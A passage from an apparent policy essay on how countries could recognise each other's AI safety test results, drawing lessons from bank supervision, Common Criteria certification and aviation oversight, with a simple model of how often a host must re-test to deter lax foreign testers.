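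A and B should begin by recognising each other's results on only a few types of test. European supervisors accepted the Office of Thrift Supervision as supervisor of the whole AIG group, although the Office's legal duties centred on one small savings bank. B would make a similar mistake if it trusted A's institute on every kind of danger just because the institute was good at hacking tests. They might start with only automated tests of what a model can do with its safeguards off. Tests of how a model tends to behave could wait until the institutes have a shared method.

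B could narrow recognition further by accepting only findings of danger. If A's institute reports that a model can break into a hardened network, B acts as though its own institute had found this. If A's institute finds nothing, B runs its own test. A then can't attract developers by making clean reports easy to get, because B doesn't accept them. The rule also fits the evidence, since a model's success at a dangerous task proves more about its abilities than a failure does. But developers would save little money, and they might avoid an institute if B would also act on its findings of danger. This is still probably the safest way to start.

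Before B accepts clean reports, the two countries need a common minimum standard for testing. The 1988 Basel accord set a minimum for bank capital but not for supervision. To avoid a similar gap, the minimum for AI tests should cover the effort put into testing as well as the scores. It could fix how many attempts a model gets at each task, how much computing power each attempt can use, and how many of the AI judge's decisions people check. Either country could still demand more in its own market.

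Developers should also have to register each test before it begins and disclose every result, so that they can't show B only the best of several scores. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparable rule in export controls on weapons technology, a "no undercut" policy that makes it harder for a buyer to shop around for a willing exporter. In an AI version, an institute that wanted to clear a model would have to explain why another member had found it dangerous.

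### How the host checks

B needs more than A's own account of its work. When European supervisors reviewed AIG's American supervisor, they had mostly that supervisor's own account to go on. B should receive the result for every task, the model version, the prompts and settings, and the transcripts. With these, B's experts could notice a broken test machine or a lenient judge, as reviewers did in the Network's joint exercise.

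Transcripts don't show what a better prompt would have produced, so B also needs the right to repeat a test. Britain and the Netherlands had no such check on Landsbanki's solvency before Icesave failed. B can't repeat an AI test without the developer's help, so it could recognise a result only if the developer keeps the tested version available to B for a year. B should choose which tests to repeat, and not tell A in advance.

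Peer review would cover the whole institute. Reviewers would need to watch the institute at work as well as read its manual, as the leniency of American state bank examiners showed. They could also borrow proficiency testing from laboratories, in which an organiser sends every laboratory the same sample and compares the answers. For AI, the organiser could hide a dangerous ability in a model and see which institutes find it. Financial reviewers have no test this direct, because nobody can create a bank with known faults for several supervisors to examine. A planted ability may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, but an institute that repeatedly misses what the others find clearly has a problem.

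### How often B has to check

In the example, A gets 4 if both countries test strictly and 5 if only A is lax. If B notices and stops recognising A's tests, a lax A gets 1. Let q be the probability that B catches A and withdraws recognition. A lax tester can then expect:

5 × (1 − q) + 1 × q = 5 − 4q

This is less than 4 when q is above 1/4, so B can deter A without catching it every time. The threshold is the same even if B would suffer some of the harm without recognition, because A's own results don't change.

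To catch A, B has to repeat the right test, see the problem and then act on it. Let r be the share of A's reports that B re-tests, d the chance that a re-test exposes a lax report, and w the chance that B then withdraws:

q = r × d × w

Measurement error lowers d. Suppose A's careless prompting makes a model score 46% on a set of dangerous tasks when careful testers would get 56% on average. If each country uses its own 156 tasks, two careful results could differ by about 11 percentage points by chance, so B can fairly accuse A only when the measured gap exceeds that margin. With a true gap of 10 points, it does so about 43% of the time. If both countries use 624 tasks, the margin halves to about 5.5 points and B catches A about 94% of the time.

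The table shows what share of A's reports B must re-test before carelessness stops paying.

| Size of each test | B always withdraws | B withdraws half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 156 tasks | 58% | Not possible |
| 624 tasks | 27% | 53% |
| No measurement error | 25% | 50% |

With the smaller test and a hesitant host, B couldn't deter A even by repeating everything. Larger tests help a lot, and so does combining evidence. If A issues ten reports a year and is careless with all of them, B can repeat three with the smaller test and have about an 81% chance of seeing at least one suspicious gap. A careful institute would also produce such a gap about 7% of the time, so the first one should lead to more tests rather than immediate withdrawal.

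Because q can never be higher than w, no amount of testing will deter A if B would withdraw recognition only a quarter of the time or less.

Slow detection also weakens the threat. If B takes a year to catch A, A gets 5 for that year and can then return to strict testing and get 4. B should therefore re-test soon after each report and exclude a careless institute for a fixed period. While excluded, A would lose the savings that recognition brings, which the example leaves out.

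### Making withdrawal believable

In finance, the weak point was often the withdrawal of recognition, because host jurisdictions didn't want to disrupt their own banks by cutting off British or Indian clearing houses.

A fallback would make it easier for B to withdraw. B could keep its own small test, good enough to catch the worst problems, or recognise two foreign institutes so that it never depends on just one. This is the same idea as the accounts that some European firms must now keep at clearing houses inside the EU. B would have to use the fallback regularly, because a test that nobody has run for two years won't work well on a new kind of model.

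B is also more likely to act if it can act in stages. It could start by re-testing every report from A, then stop accepting one type of test, and only then end recognition. The first stage does very little harm to B's companies, so A should expect B to use it. B also needs the power to skip the stages in an emergency. Aviation combines shared standards with national discretion in this way. In 2015 Britain stopped flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh after an airliner from there crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues describe this as a bilateral decision within an international framework.

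Each country should have to give the other notice before it changes a pass mark, a method or its institute's resources. The European Commission took 16 months to end recognition after Canada postponed its new credit rating rules. Developers can release several generations of AI models in that time, so a notice should start a review that must finish within weeks.

Recognition should also expire. A result should lapse when the developer changes the model significantly, or when testers find a much better way to draw out what it can do. Recognition of the institute might last two years. An expiry date has little effect if the host keeps extending it, so A and B could agree that neither can renew without publishing a new peer review.

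### Common Criteria

Governments already run an arrangement with many of these features for computer security products. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, which dates from 2000, about 30 countries accept one another's certificates for products such as firewalls and disk encryption.

A company that wants a certificate pays a licensed laboratory to test its product against published requirements. A national certification body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate that the other members recognise. Before a country can issue recognised certificates, experts from other members watch its certification body work through real cases. Members then review one another's schemes periodically.

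Some members accept certificates but do not issue them. Cyprus joined as one of these "certificate consuming" countries in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The text published by Common Criteria also allows a member to decline a certificate for a particular use, such as protecting classified information, without rejecting it for other uses.

In 2014 the members narrowed what they recognise. Common Criteria certificates have seven levels, from EAL 1 to EAL 7, and higher levels require deeper examination. Members had recognised ordinary certificates up to EAL 4. The new terms date from 8 September 2014, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from Germany's cybersecurity agency, BSI. Members now generally recognise certificates only up to EAL 2 unless the laboratory followed a "collaborative protection profile".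 An international group of experts writes each profile for one type of product, together with instructions for testing it. In late 2025, for example, the disk encryption group was revising its instructions and taking public comments.

The members therefore rely on one another for basic checks of many products, and for deeper checks only where they have agreed on the test in detail. They avoided a sudden break by continuing to recognise certificates issued before the change. A smaller group of European countries also kept a separate agreement that covers higher levels, which suggests that close partners can go further without waiting for everyone else.

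Common Criteria is a good model for the institutions but a weaker one for the tests. A firewall has a known purpose, and its certificate covers one version. An AI model can do things that nobody thought to test for, so a profile written last year could miss the ability that matters most. Under Common Criteria, companies also choose and pay the laboratories that test their products, which gives the laboratories a reason to please them. The scheme depends on certification bodies to counter that incentive, and an AI version would need the same protection.

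### Other proposals

Trager and colleagues propose that an International AI Organization certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country has adopted minimum standards and can enforce them. Other countries would refuse imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to export advanced chips to those countries.

The proposal borrows from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how well governments oversee their airlines and publishes the results. It can't ground airlines, but the US aviation authority can bar a country's airlines from the US if it finds that the country falls short of ICAO standards. China accepts foreign flight crew licences only if the rules they were issued under meet ICAO's minimum standards.

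Trager and colleagues also suggest requiring countries to write the import ban into their own law before they can be certified. Punishing a country with weak standards usually requires other governments to find the political will, as the EU struggled to do with clearing houses. An automatic ban would apply unless governments found the will to stop it. In the example, this would push w towards 1. Trager and colleagues admit that such an agreement is harder to start and that if one important market left, others could follow. The ban would also be hard to apply now that so much software is written with AI's help, since customs officials can't easily tell which models contributed to a product.

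Chips are easier to track. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes barring countries without a certified regime from importing advanced chips, and notes that only one to three companies dominate many steps in the AI supply chain. The proposal assumes that the best models will keep needing huge numbers of chips, and it would do little about a country that already has them and tests its models badly.

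Mehta's proposal, which borrows from the Basel rules, works on models instead of countries. A model's "effective compute-at-risk" is:

training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models in the industry. A high score, or few hours of expert testing, leads to tighter controls, such as slower deployment, restricted tools and more independent audits. If an institute spent 50 hours on a model instead of 500, the developer would face stricter controls, so developers would have less reason to choose a hasty institute. They would still have no reason to avoid one that spends many hours but tests incompetently. Mehta designed the system for models that developers use internally and would extend it to released products later.

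A third approach is to accredit private evaluators through existing arrangements. National accreditation bodies check many kinds of laboratories against the standard ISO/IEC 17025. They review one another and accept one another's accreditations under an international arrangement that their association, ILAC, launched in 2000. Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers of proficiency tests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites both standards in discussing how to set up private bodies to verify AI.

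| Proposal | What others rely on | Who checks it | Penalty for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | A country's rules and enforcement | A new international body | Loss of trade |
| Basel-style floors | Shared measures for each model | National authorities | Tighter controls on the model |
| Accreditation | A private evaluator | Accreditation bodies that review one another | Loss of accreditation |

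Accreditation looks easiest to start because the institutions already exist. Its main weakness is that accreditors check whether a laboratory can carry out a defined method properly, and the most important AI tests don't yet have a defined method. It would work for multiple-choice tests well before it worked for a cyber range. Jurisdictional certification has the strongest penalty but needs the agreement of the countries with the most to lose. The measures Mehta proposes could be added to either, once someone replaces the placeholder weights with tested ones.

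### A British test in Ottawa and Brussels

Suppose Canada's government has to decide whether its departments may use GPT-6.2 Astra, and it has agreed to accept AISI's findings of danger from cyber tests. Canada could respond to such a finding by warning its departments at once and asking how well OpenAI protects the model from theft, but it would need a separate test of the safeguards on the released product.

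AISI could send the transcripts to Canada through existing Five Eyes channels. Canada could then rerun the test without the router mistake. Three runs would cost about $500 at AISI's median price and take about 15 hours each. If fixing the router cut the model's success rate from 100% to 50%, three runs would have an 88% chance of producing at least one failure. Canada would get a result that AISI hasn't yet published, for a tiny fraction of the cost of building its own range.

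This works only if AISI lends the range, OpenAI provides the same version of the model, and the US government does not object. The agreement should also specify that if a third country blocks a test, Canada will treat the model as untested, because the lack of a report does not show that the model is safe.

The legal powers of the EU's AI Office give it a stronger right to re-test than Canada has, but the AI Act's confidentiality rules could make it harder to exchange details with AISI. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that the two bodies begin with a memorandum of understanding. The bodies would also agree on who evaluates which systems, develop a consistent way to accredit the people who build evaluations, and pay for researchers to spend time in both offices.

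Thurnherr and colleagues put joint tests of released models in their closest category of cooperation, but would keep separate any tests that need sensitive information or special access. Zero Energy partly fits both descriptions, because OpenAI has released the model but AISI tested it without safeguards. A first agreement between Britain and the EU might therefore cover only the public version. The AI Office could still use AISI's cyber finding as a reason to run its own test.

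### Secrecy

Sharing transcripts with more governments makes leaks more likely. Trager and colleagues would limit this risk by leaving each country in charge of its own developers, so that the international body sees how governments regulate rather than how companies build their models. They also point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which needed secret intelligence to judge countries' nuclear programmes. To protect it, the agency made staff sign confidentiality agreements, restricted the material to a few people and accepted private briefings for its director general. According to research they cite, these precautions led countries to share more.

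AI institutes could do something similar by letting foreign experts read transcripts on their premises without taking copies. This is slower than sending files, and it won't satisfy a government that fears espionage. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) also warns that countries may stay out of the most serious agreements because they suspect others of secretly breaking them. More secrecy makes that suspicion worse. Recognition of the most sensitive tests will probably stay within small groups of allies, which Trager and colleagues expect to share more readily. They add that a small group has less legitimacy with the countries it leaves out.

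### Cost and countries that can't test

Staffing is a bigger problem than money. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates that the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test frontier models for safety have only a few hundred full-time staff doing this work. Ten institutes would need 90 reviews if each reviewed the other nine, but only ten if they reviewed each institute jointly and shared the results. Re-tests also take staff, which is another reason to do a few large ones instead of many small ones.

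Most countries can't contribute much testing. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found that most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. These countries could join as Cyprus joined Common Criteria, by accepting others' results without issuing their own. A country that issues no reports can't attract developers with lenient ones, so it adds no risk of a race downward.

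However, it does have to trust the others. Trager and colleagues propose that the international body monitor companies for governments that ask, which would spare those governments the cost of building an agency. A recognition arrangement could also give these members the right to request a re-test by a second institute and to add tasks in their own languages. Kenya's institute, for example, could then have the tasks it wrote for the Network rerun with a different judge.

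### Political withdrawal

A host could also misuse the safeguards that let it withdraw. For example, a government could let an AI agreement expire to win a concession on trade or data, much as the European Commission tried to do with the Swiss stock exchanges.

A recognition arrangement for AI should let the host country repeat another country's tests, because repeated tests are the main protection against a careless institute. But the host could also use extra tests to obstruct imports. The International Electrotechnical Commission, which runs international schemes for testing electrical products, prevents this by forbidding countries to repeat a test that another has done. A better compromise for AI would make the host pay for its own re-tests and stop it from delaying a product while they run, unless it has already found a discrepancy.

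The agreement could list the permitted technical grounds for withdrawal and require the host's institute to publish its assessment before ministers decide. Ministers could still ignore the assessment, but companies and other governments would know whether B had stopped trusting A's tests or was using withdrawal as leverage in another dispute.
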